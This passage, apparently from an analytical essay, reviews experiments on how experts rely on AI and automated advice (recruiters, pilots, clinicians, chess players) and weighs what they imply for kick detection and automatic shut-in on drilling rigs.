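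A second experiment, with 88 engineering students, tested that explanation. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and the participant then answered questions about what the readings had shown. Of the eleven who accepted the diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the actual flow was much lower. Only one participant knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Eleven people are too few to estimate the proportions reliably, but participants seem to have rarely given too little weight to evidence they knew about.

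The experiment also tested whether the aid's record affected how often participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Half the participants had seen the aid fail at the start of the session, and two of those 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. But a longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make participants more likely to accept the wrong one, at least over a few hours. Among those who had never seen a failure, six of 22 accepted it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 after 20.

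One further result counts against the sceptics' case. Among participants in the longer session, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest, but did not take significantly longer. The extra checking took little time in this task because it meant only a click or two, whereas a driller who skips a flow check saves far more time.

People who experience one kind of failure may also learn to guard only against that kind. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, exposed some of their 24 participants to missed alarms in training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those exposed to the misses became less complacent about the alarm and made fewer omission errors than the others, but they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors.

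### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model with 181 professional recruiters, who judged from job applications whether candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The recruiters were experts at screening applicants but didn't normally judge mathematical ability alone. The applications came from real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could score the recruiters' decisions. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had one that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. Each recruiter judged 12 applications for practice and then 32 that counted. The analysis covers the 162 who passed an attention check.

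Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with an AI that was 75% accurate spent about ten seconds more, while those with an 85% accurate AI took about as long as recruiters without AI. Recruiters followed the more accurate AI about 74% of the time and the less accurate one about 53%. This fits the prediction that people put less effort into checking a more accurate system.

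The 85% AI saved hardly any time compared with having no AI, so the result does not show that good advice saved time by cutting out checks. Recruiters clicked to open sections of an application, and the number of clicks didn't differ significantly between those with the 85% AI and those with the worse one. Those with the worse AI apparently opened much the same evidence but spent longer on it. They may have been reading more carefully, or trying to work out why the AI disagreed with them.

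The effect on accuracy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Recruiters made the right decision in about 72% of cases without AI, 74% with the better AI and 75% with the worse one, and the difference between the two AIs was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters did better with the worse AI only on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence, and the evidence for that was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

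In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as having performed "very well", with "very pleased" developers and "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as having performed "well", with "pleased" developers and "some" mistakes. Any of these words might have affected how hard people worked. Collins doubts that the figures 85% and 75% made any difference. He expects the accuracy result not to replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time.

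His criticism leaves out the practice round, in which recruiters judged eight applications with their assigned AI and learned after each one whether they had been right. This gave them some direct experience of the AI's quality, but it can't have been much, since an AI that is right 85% of the time makes about one mistake in eight cases and one that is right 75% of the time makes two. Over the 32 applications that counted, the worse AI would have made about eight mistakes and the better one about five, so recruiters using the worse AI had more occasions to stop and think. To separate the effect of the AI's description from that of its actual accuracy, researchers would have to give some recruiters the better AI with the worse one's description, and others the worse AI with the better one's description.

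### Less time to check

If people decide faster because they skip checks, those with less time should rely more on advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009) that found this. With plenty of time, operators tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, with less time to second-guess the aid, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid alone or better.

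Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had participants screen luggage X-rays with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of their two laboratory experiments, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. An aid could reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. This is consistent with the online experiment described earlier, in which people accepted more wrong advice when they saw it first.

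If operators see the software's advice only after making their own judgment, they still examine the evidence independently, but they lose much of the time saving. A driller who must diagnose a problem before seeing the software's diagnosis won't decide much sooner than a driller without the software.

### Checking an AI's answers with another AI

Software can also help with the checking. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the US public, none recruited as experts, to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation written by a language model. The percentages of right and wrong answers judged correctly in this table are approximate because they were calculated from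 the published averages.

| What participants checked against | Mean time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation by a language model | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The explanation cut the time by almost half, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who read the explanation missed most of the AI's wrong answers. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this because most of the AI's answers were right, and a more accurate AI would make the problem even harder to see. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest overall accuracy of the three groups, at about 92%.

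The comparison put the explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes produced objections anyway, but participants often read an argument for a false answer after being told that a different AI would check it. The results show that a check may be worth little when it consists of reading a second AI's opinion. They cannot show how often people skip a check altogether, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened enough of the supporting material.

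Reading the three paragraphs instead of the full article saved people nearly 13 seconds per judgement, and they caught wrong answers at least as often. This is a counterexample to the sceptics' general claim that the time saved is checking left undone. Most of the time saved was presumably time spent scrolling. However, people also rejected more correct answers, which on a rig would mean more unnecessary flow checks.

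### Efficiency or neglect

Checking less doesn't always make decisions worse. Participants in the life-support experiment gradually stopped opening readings they didn't need, which Manzey and colleagues regard as an improvement in how they worked. As Collins points out, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study whose AI was 85% accurate were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every recommendation. Counting every skipped check as automation bias misclassifies people who have correctly judged that the advice is more accurate than their own decisions would be.

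Researchers need to know which evidence could have changed a decision to tell whether the time saved came from efficiency or neglect. Manzey and colleagues drew up such a list of necessary readings before their experiment. For the driller with a pit gain, the list might include the flow meter and a call to whoever is in charge of the pits, but not a second look at the drilling speed. The driller could then skip the second look without affecting the decision, but skipping the call would mean trusting the software.

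Even then, skipping a necessary check may be reasonable if the advice is very reliable and the stakes are low. Researchers could use the formula to test whether drillers skip checks for this reason. They would vary the software's error rate and the harm from a missed kick separately, and record how often drillers check. Efficient drillers would check more when either went up. If a well has so little margin that a missed kick does ten times the harm, they should check diagnoses there that they would accept elsewhere. Drillers who check equally rarely in that well and in others are probably acting out of habit.

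Researchers would have to include some wrong diagnoses in such a test and report the results for those separately from the overall score. They would also have to find out what drillers took in. Eye tracking in a well-control simulator can show that a driller looked at the flow meter, but not whether the reading registered. In the first life-support experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Researchers would therefore have to stop the simulator and ask the driller what the meter showed.

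## The case that the form of the support decides the result

Many people who design decision support think it is a mistake to compare experts who have AI advice with experts who don't, as proponents and sceptics both tend to do. A driller with a pit gain might see a flashing alert, a chart of expected and actual volumes, or the words "mud transfer", either before or after forming a view. These designers argue that such differences decide how soon the driller acts and how much the driller checks, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to any one system.

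A chart is information-based support, and a diagnosis is recommendation-based support. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) describe how an expert with organised evidence reasons forward from the situation to a decision, while an expert with a recommendation starts from the answer and works backward to check whether it holds up. An expert working backward can easily overlook a factor that the software left out, because nothing on the screen shows it.

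### Pilots choosing where to divert

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with 32 professional pilots, who flew alone in a simulator and had to choose another airport when they could not reach their destination. Every pilot had a tablet that listed the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel for each nearby airport. There were four groups of eight pilots, three of which also had AI support. One group got up to three recommended airports once the problem arose. Another got "continuous support", which highlighted possible drawbacks, such as a wet runway, in yellow and red from normal flight onwards, but made no recommendations. The third got the highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

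In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the other aircraft that would divert there for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic. In another scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and almost everyone chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, which the software also recommended.

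| Support | Hamburg closed: chose Hanover without considering traffic | Engine failure: mean time saved compared with the table alone |
|---|---|---|
| Table alone | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 s |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 s |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 s |

The increase from one pilot to six is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.02), though Zhang and colleagues made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. The designers' case also depends on a difference between the forms of support, for which the evidence is weaker. The same test gives p ≈ 0.16 for recommendations alone against both forms together, and p ≈ 0.30 for recommendations against continuous support. With eight pilots in each group, either difference could easily be due to chance.

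Four pilots with continuous support chose Hanover although the tablet never recommended it. Berlin, a better choice, had slightly wet runways, which the tablet marked in red. Pilots who had only the table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them. Many pilots who saw highlights found the red hard to ignore even though they judged the runways safe. A highlight can therefore work much like a recommendation, especially if it marks one drawback but not a bigger one.

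The decision times don't show a simple trade-off between speed and accuracy. In the Hamburg scenario, where pilots had plenty of time, the groups' decision times did not differ significantly, so the pilots who overlooked the traffic apparently saved little time. In a third scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the 95% interval ran from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. Many of the pilots with both kinds had already picked Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check the suggestion first.

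Zhang and colleagues started timing when the pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode. Their figures therefore leave out the minutes that pilots with continuous support had already spent looking at airports. Part of the time saved is work these pilots did earlier, which is still useful because time is much scarcer in an emergency than in normal flight. But the preparation has to fit what happens. Pilots who had planned for a quick landing got little help from their plans when Hamburg closed and they needed a convenient airport near the destination.

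When asked what helped most, 30 of the 32 pilots named the quick overview of a lot of information. All four groups got this overview from the table, which needs no AI. Pilots now gather the same facts from several sources, so putting them in one place may have saved the most time. The experiment could not measure this because no group worked with today's tools.

### Clinicians who answered before the recommendation arrived

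*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems more favourable to recommendations. The researchers asked 35 clinicians to judge whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each clinician judged 12 cases based on real ones. For each case, they listened to a spoken report of roughly 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to finish answering. Three cases had no AI support. In another three, a display organised the findings as they came up in the report and marked abnormal ones. The other six added a recommendation on each treatment to this display when the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that nine of its 12 recommendations were right.

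Clinicians were more likely to be right when AI gave them both information and recommendations than when they had no AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). A clinician who is right 55% of the time without AI would be right about 69% of the time with this support. Organised information alone had an odds ratio of 1.26 compared with no AI (95% interval 0.79 to 1.98), which is consistent with anything from a modest loss to a large gain. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive (p = 0.15).

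The support did not change decision time, which Mastrianni and colleagues measured from the start of the report as a share of the time allowed. It could hardly have done so, because clinicians gave about half their first answers after hearing only the ambulance crew's information and the first vital signs. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the clinician moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

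This makes the gain in accuracy hard to attribute to the recommendations. After a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 decisions. Whether the recommendation was right had no detectable effect on whether they answered correctly. Clinicians had the same kind of display in both sets of cases until the end of the report, yet final answers given before that point were right 64% of the time in cases that would later show a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with organised information only. A little of that gap may arise because the early answers exclude clinicians who later corrected themselves.

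Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation made clinicians stop and think, and several clinicians described doing so. That pause may have helped in some cases, but it can't explain the better answers clinicians gave before any recommendation was visible. Chance could account for much of the difference. The experiment also suggests that wrong advice does less harm when it reaches people who have already made up their minds. Of the 71 decisions in which a clinician was still working on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared, only two changed to a wrong answer.

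The recommendation came at the start of the decision in the diversion study and near the end in the trauma study. As the designers would expect, this difference in timing may explain why pilots followed bad advice much more often than clinicians did. But the tasks, the professions and the quality of the advice also differed. Giving the same experts the same recommendation at different points in the decision would test the effect of timing directly.

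### Alerts and conversations

Timing matters even more when the expert doesn't know anything is wrong. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues compared two assistants in a cockpit simulator with 23 volunteer pilots. The researchers built one of them, LISA, which compares the state of the aircraft with reports of past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked. The other was a general assistant based on Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, with access to aircraft manuals and other aviation documents. It responded only when pilots typed or spoke a question.

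Both groups had to fly a fully loaded light aircraft out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, at 39°C. On the first flight the engine was losing power, and the only early sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The correct decision was to abandon the take-off. None of the pilots with the general assistant did so, compared with 80% of those with LISA. On the second flight the engine worked, but the wind favoured a runway that led into a canyon. All the pilots with LISA climbed clear of the mountains within two attempts, compared with 36% of those with the general assistant.

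Nine of the 11 pilots in the general assistant's group didn't consult it on the second flight. The other two consulted it, got the wrong flap setting for take-off, and crashed. Arnold and colleagues say the assistant led directly to these crashes. It probably contributed, since it confirmed a mistaken belief that most pilots bring from training aircraft. But judging by the percentages, five of the nine pilots who didn't consult it also crashed, so the other two might have crashed anyway.

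Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the groups, even with so few pilots. The cause is less clear. LISA warned pilots about the dangerous runway and reminded them to set the flaps, the two things they had to get right. It therefore differed from the general assistant in what it told them, as well as in when and how briefly it told them. A printed card with the same sentences might have saved as many of them. No group flew without AI. LISA's developers also designed the scenarios, basing them on real accidents of the kind LISA draws on.

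Arnold and colleagues don't state the size of the LISA group, and they report only on pilots who chose to fly. Refusing to take off in those conditions was a safe decision, so their results omit some correct decisions. They also didn't time decisions. The LISA group reached a safe height in 10.8% less time, but that measures how well they flew.

Still, the first flight shows a limit of an assistant that only answers questions. A pilot who hasn't noticed the low engine reading has no reason to ask about it. Such an assistant would have been equally useless on the Deepwater Horizon at 9.01 p.m., when the drill-pipe pressure began to rise, apparently unnoticed.

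A chatbot may work better when people know what they want to find out. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4o or a dashboard of charts. Both tools gave access to the same simulated factory data, and all the managers did the same three tasks, in order of increasing complexity. Managers with the chatbot finished the less demanding tasks faster and found the work less taxing overall. Both advantages shrank as the tasks grew harder, and neither tool was consistently more accurate.

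Figliè and colleagues expected this because a dashboard keeps several readings in view, whereas someone using a chatbot has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to compare them. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice and fatigue may also have affected the results. The participants were managers analysing factory records, with no emergency under way. A persistent display should help a driller most in the hard case, when the flow, pit volume and pump pressure readings disagree. Typing a question also takes the driller's hands and eyes away from the controls.

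### A warning or a move

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because a computer can judge every decision. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. The players played full games under three conditions. In some games, software showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked the same kind of moment as important but didn't name a move. They also played games without help.

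Players did better when they were shown the best move or warned that the position was critical than when they had no help. Seeing the best move improved the immediate move more, and players moved quickly, but they made more mistakes and took longer on their next moves, which they made without help. Players who got the warning slowed down and improved less on the immediate move, but they played better afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move from the warning alone, while weaker players gained less from it.

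Timing only the assisted move would therefore have overstated the time saved by naming it. Poulidis and colleagues' summary for the business schools INSEAD and Wharton gives no times in seconds, so the net saving is unknown. The experiment shows that a good answer can have a drawback later. Because the software was almost always right, the experiment doesn't show whether a warning protects people from a bad answer.

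*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) gives an extreme example from the board game Othello. One player's first message to an AI assistant was "[W]here?!" and the next four were all "now?". The player got moves from the assistant without having to understand the board.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, describe a related problem. The best move on paper may assume perfect play afterwards, which the person can't supply. They start from a standard principle for choosing actions in a sequence, which is to maximise

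value of an action = immediate gain + value of the situation it leads to

A strong chess program evaluates the position after a move as if the program itself will play the rest of the game. If a person will play on instead, the software should estimate how well that person can do from the position, and it may do better to suggest a simpler move.

After shutting in a well, the crew must still interpret the pressures and plan the kill. A driller who closed the well because the screen recommended it may start that work with a poorer understanding of the situation than one who had worked out that the well was flowing. But a kicking well keeps taking in fluid while the driller thinks, whereas a chess player who gets a warning can think for another minute and lose only time on the clock. Poulidis and colleagues accept that naming the action may be better when speed matters more than reflection,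 provided the advice is reliable.

### What the remedies cost

Designers have several ways to give experts an answer while still keeping them thinking, but each uses some of the time the answer was supposed to save.

A system can require users to enter their own judgement before it shows its own. Several of the pilots in the diversion study suggested this. One compared it to crew training, in which a captain holds back an opinion so that the first officer will give an independent one. But for a driller, this gives up most of the time saving. If the driller takes four minutes to reach a diagnosis and another half minute to compare it with the software's, the decision takes longer than it would without the software, unless a matching diagnosis cuts short further deliberation.

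Requiring an initial judgement also reduces the effect of good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that it can make people less likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice Evidence from Chess Players* reports that players ignored too much high-quality advice and that weaker players lost the most by sticking to their first idea. Time pressure seems to make people hold on to whatever came first. In one experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues cite, lay participants saw the AI's prediction first, and they moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. In another, participants answered first, and more time made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendation. A hurried driller may therefore stick to the software's diagnosis if he sees it first, or to a mistaken one of his own if he makes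 that first.

A less demanding remedy is to show the evidence before the recommendation. The driller then gets help while forming a view, and this may add only the time it takes to read a chart. In the trauma study, a third of the decisions were over before the recommendation appeared, which shows the danger of waiting too long. Continuous support avoids most of that delay by showing the evidence during routine work, but it takes attention during that work. Somebody also still has to choose what to highlight, as the red marks on Berlin's runways showed.

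An uncertainty estimate takes almost no time to read but may take a while to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which showing the model's confidence helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. This depends on calibration, meaning that about 70% of the diagnoses labelled 70% likely turn out to be right. A program calibrated on normal drilling may be badly miscalibrated when the crew sends returning mud overboard, which removes half the program's usual evidence. Users also need to know what to do with the estimate. Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed a physician who said a "medium risk" label would leave him or her asking whether the treatment was recommended.

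Finally, the software can withhold advice when its confidence is low. Suppose it would diagnose 90 of 100 pit gains correctly, but it gives no diagnosis for the 20 where its confidence is lowest, which include eight of its ten errors. The driller then sees 80 diagnoses with two errors, an error rate of one in 40 instead of one in ten. If a decision takes two minutes with a diagnosis and six without, withholding those 20 raises the average from two minutes to 2.8. The driller keeps most of the time saving but gets no help with the 20 hardest cases.

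*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such a system, using 455 participants recruited online. Participants made eight personal-finance decisions, each time giving their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. For about half the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

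Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 53.3% after the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% when it had always advised. Among the other 340, it was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues call the first group experts but make clear that this refers to how participants saw themselves. The estimate for this group is also rather imprecise, because its 115 people were divided between two conditions. The finding is at best weak evidence about drillers, whose confidence rests on training and experience.

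The comparison is also complicated because, where one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation to switch to an equally good option, even if the participant had already chosen well. Confident participants may have become less receptive because the AI contradicted them without improving their choice. In that case, cutting out needless advice would help, but less of the benefit would come from silence itself.

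The AI also withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was judged beneficial. All its advice was good, so accepting more of it could not do harm. The experiment doesn't show whether people would trust a system too much if it gave advice only when confident, which is the main worry in well control. Wolczynski and colleagues report better accuracy among the self-rated experts, but as an exploratory result.

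### One pit gain under each design

Suppose the pits gain ten barrels in eight minutes. Slightly more mud is flowing out than in, the pump pressure is steady, and a note records a mud transfer at about that time but not the amount. The software estimates a 70% chance of a harmless transfer and a 30% chance of an influx, and these estimates are well calibrated. The driller could see any of the following.

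| Form of support | What appears on the screen | What the driller still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attention signal | "Unexplained pit gain" | Find the cause |
| Organised information | Expected and actual pit volume on one chart, with the transfer marked and the flow readings beside it | Judge whether the transfer explains the gain |
| Diagnosis | "Mud transfer" | Decide whether to believe it |
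| Initial judgement first | "Kick, transfer or unsure?", followed by "mud transfer" | Make a full diagnosis, then compare |
| Evidence first | The chart, followed half a minute later by "mud transfer" | Form a view while the diagnosis is pending |
| Uncertainty shown | "Mud transfer 70%, influx 30%" | Work out what a 30% risk calls for |
| Advice withheld | "Cause unclear" | Find the cause, knowing that the case is hard |
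| Chatbot | Nothing until the driller asks about the pits | Notice the gain and think of the question |

The bare diagnosis is the quickest to read and would be right seven times in ten, but it would encourage the wrong action every time. On the invented figures used earlier, a flow check is worthwhile if the chance of a kick is above about one in 600, and here the chance is 30%, which is 180 times higher. The driller should check the well even though the most likely explanation is harmless. Showing the 30% at least reveals the risk, and "cause unclear" would probably prompt a check too. A blank screen would be much worse than "cause unclear", because the driller might take it to mean that all is well.

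A recommendation to "do a flow check" would suit this case better than any of the diagnoses. It would give the driller a definite action and add a check instead of displacing one. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar proposal for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in which software suggests the laboratory tests that would most reduce doctors' uncertainty. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that software could estimate how likely a new piece of information is to change the decision and how long it would take to get.

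For the driller, that would mean comparing a flow check with a call to whoever is in charge of the pits. If the whole gain is an influx, fluid is entering at about one and a quarter barrels a minute, so little more than one barrel would enter during a one-minute call. The call could save the crew a 15-minute flow check if the answer fully accounted for the ten-barrel gain. In a faster kick, or a well with less margin, the flow check should come first. Neither the diversion study nor the trauma study tested advice about what to check next.

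## The case for automating the urgent step

The driller still has to read any advice, decide whether to believe it and work the controls. People who want to automate the urgent step think these tasks are the slowest part of the response and that better advice would not remove them. Juliana Bond of Safe Influx, an Aberdeen company that sells automatic shut-in, says the driller has to remember up to five readings, move the pipe precisely and sometimes operate a blowout preventer that crews don't use every day. The driller also has a reason to hesitate that a clearer screen would not remove, because a needless shut-in may harm the driller's career.

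If the driller does nothing, an automatic shut-in system closes the well, while a system that only advises leaves it open. Suppose software detects 95 of 100 kicks. If it only advises, and busy drillers fail to act in time on one warning in five, they close 76 wells in time. If it shuts in the wells automatically, and drillers wrongly cancel one real shut-in in 50, about 93 wells close in time.

The same change also makes false alarms more likely to cause needless shut-ins. At the rate of five per kick assumed earlier, those 100 kicks would come with about 500 false alarms. Drillers with time to check might dismiss nine in ten, leaving 50 needless shut-ins, while drillers with only a few seconds to cancel might stop half, leaving 250.

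### An automatic shut-in, step by step

Safe Influx's system works while the rig is drilling ahead, and it follows fixed rules instead of learning from data. The company's managing director, Bryan Atchison, in *Automated Well Control Value Proposition*, sets out its logic in a flow chart. Together with Bond's description, the chart gives this sequence:

1. The oil company and the drilling contractor agree on a trigger, typically an influx of five barrels or a 10% rise in flow, and the driller enters it.
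2. The controller compares the flow with that limit. If the flow exceeds it, a short delay begins.
3. The controller raises the drill pipe to space it out and checks the flow again.
4. It stops the top drive (the motor that turns the pipe) and the mud pumps.
5. After another delay, it checks whether the well is still flowing with the pumps off.
6. If so, it closes the preventer that the crew selected in advance. A ram takes about 30 seconds to close and an annular preventer about 45.

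A touchscreen shows the driller the current step and the next one. Atchison and Dunphy (2024) report in *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control into rig control* that the driller can interrupt at any point with an emergency stop or by switching the system off. This protects against a false shut-in, but it also lets a crew that has misread the well stop a necessary one, as a crew as sure of a "bladder effect" as the Deepwater Horizon's might well have done.

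Step 5 is effectively a short flow check, so this kind of automation saves time without dropping the most important check. If the step let through only one in ten of the 500 false alarms, 50 would be left for the driller to cancel. But the delay before the check has to be long enough for mud to drain from the surface lines, and every extra second lets more fluid into a kicking well. All three checks also depend on flow readings, so a faulty meter could make any of them wrong. A sound well can also keep flowing after the pumps stop if the rock returns mud it took up earlier. Atchison lists this problem, known as ballooning, among the system's future developments.

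He also lists connections and tripping (moving the pipe in or out of the well) as future work. This is a large gap because many kicks begin during connections. The system would not have been monitoring the Macondo well either, because the crew there was replacing mud with seawater, not drilling.

A more sensitive system can trigger the shut-in. In managed pressure drilling, the crew seals the top of the annulus and controls the pressure in the well with an adjustable valve, which lets them handle small influxes without closing the preventer. Atchison and Wuest (2021), in *The Integration of Managed Pressure Drilling MPD and Automated Well Control Technology*, describe a combined system. When the pressure-control system identifies an influx too large for it to handle, the automatic sequence closes the well. An AI detector could presumably do the same job. The quality of the decision would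 then depend on the detector, however reliably the machinery carried it out.

### Whether the sequence works, and whether it beats a crew

The trials provide good evidence that the machinery carries out its programmed steps. In October 2019 the system detected an influx and completed the whole sequence on a 40-year-old land rig. Net Zero Technology Centre's *Safe Influx achieves a successful field trial of Automated Well Control technology* (2019) reports a week of installation, tests and demonstrations. The centre had helped fund the work under its earlier name.

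Later, Safe Influx and the equipment maker NOV connected the system to NOV's rig controls, first on a simulator and then on a test rig in Texas. At each stage, they aimed to show that the system and the controls could work together and that the sequence would finish once the system detected an influx. Atchison and Dunphy report that both stages met both aims. On the test rig, the team imitated a kick by running a second pump, which produces a clean rise in flow at a known moment. This is a fair test of the controls but a very easy case for the detector. The team did not compare the system's speed with a crew's.

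Atchison and Dunphy also acknowledge that the system as a whole lacks a certified level of reliability. The controller could support one, but the rig equipment it would have to work with has no such certification.

The evidence that the system outperforms a crew is mostly the developer's own claims. Bond writes that in comparison tests the system shut in the well "up to five times faster" than manual shut-in, with 20 to 25% of the influx. Elsewhere the company has said that the influx was 10 to 20% of the manual figure and that real drillers took part in simulator tests. OGV Energy's *Simulator tests show life saving potential of new oilfield product* gives the developer's account of simulator runs with and without the system, across a range of reservoirs, formation pressures and mud weights. JPT's *Weatherford and Safe Influx To Combine Technologies in New Agreement* repeats the speed figure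 but attributes it to the company. Bond doesn't say how many drillers took part, what alarms they had or how long they took.

Those details matter because the claimed reduction in influx depends heavily on how slow the crew was. At three barrels a minute, about the rate in the earlier example, a five-barrel trigger takes 1 minute 40 seconds to reach. An annular preventer takes another 45 seconds to close. Even if every other step took no time, just over seven barrels would enter the well. If that is 20 to 25% of the manual influx, the crew must have let in 29 to 36 barrels, which takes 10 to 12 minutes. A crew might take that long if distracted, but should be faster when alert.

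Some of the difference may also come from the alarm setting. Atchison's timeline for a manual shut-in gives 10 to 15 barrels as a common trigger, while the automatic sequence starts at about five. A crew could use a five-barrel alarm without automating anything else. To measure what automation itself adds, a test would have to use the same alarm setting for manual and automatic shut-ins.

An older experiment suggests that a prepared driller needs little time to respond. Mazerov's *Automatic well control system designed to remove guesswork in kick detection* describes tests in which Statoil injected gas into a loop of pipe. The software detected the influx in less than a minute. The driller then confirmed the alarm, stopped the pump and shut in, and the whole response took less than two minutes. A driller late in a busy shift would probably be slower, because drillers in a test expect an alarm.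 Even Godhavn, the Statoil researcher who argued for automatic well control, said that shut-in "should not be fully automatic" and that the driller should make the decision.

Safe Influx's figure of a 94% reduction in human error comes from a desk study that broke the manual and automated procedures into tasks, identified the possible errors in each, and estimated their likelihood. The study did not count real drillers' mistakes. *Automated Well Control Improves Reliability and Reduces Risk in Well Construction* (2023), the company's conference paper, describes the result as a reduction in exposure to human factors, while Atchison's slides describe it as a reduction in the probability of human error. A large reduction is unsurprising if software does most of the driller's tasks, because the driller then has fewer chances to make a mistake. Faults in the sensors or the logic are not human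 errors and would need a separate count.

Atchison himself uses a lower figure of 70% in his model of what kicks and blowouts cost. The model includes blowouts, recovery from kicks, spills and deaths, but not false shut-ins. This omission favours automation, because false shut-ins are the cost automation is most likely to increase.

### Instructions that pilots are trained to follow

Airliners have long carried a system that comes close to automating an urgent decision. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon one of them could come too close. In the simplest case,

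time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots could collide in 20 seconds. The collision avoidance system TCAS first warns the pilots about the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

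Most pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand, although some Airbus autopilots can do it for them. Pilots learn to start it within about five seconds and to follow the TCAS instruction even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. A collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people in 2002, shows why that rule matters. One crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend, while the other followed a controller's instruction to descend despite its TCAS instruction to climb.

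It makes sense for pilots to obey TCAS promptly because its task is narrow. It only has to keep one aircraft apart from others that report their altitude, and it does this with vertical movement alone. Its developers tested the logic on huge numbers of simulated encounters, and it has been in service for decades. Pilots respond with a single manoeuvre that they practise. A false instruction usually does little harm, because the crew can return to the assigned altitude within a minute or two. The pilots also have few better sources of evidence to consult in 20 seconds.

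An automatic shut-in has a similarly well-defined response, but the system has to distinguish a kick from several harmless events that look the same at the surface. Wells differ more than encounters between aircraft do, and shutting in a well that has no kick can leave the pipe stuck. The comparison with aircraft is therefore much stronger for a violent kick than for a slow one that leaves time for a flow check.

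### Letting the machine judge separately

The argument from speed assumes that the machine judges about as well as the expert. Alyaev and colleagues' geosteering contest gives some support for that, because an algorithm beat 28 of 29 qualified participants. The result is less lopsided than it sounds, though. The algorithm averaged 72.5% of the best possible score and the top participant 78.6%. Another person also beat the algorithm, with 73.6%, but Alyaev and colleagues excluded him because of technical problems. They also excluded everyone who failed to reach the target sand layers, which made the remaining group look better.

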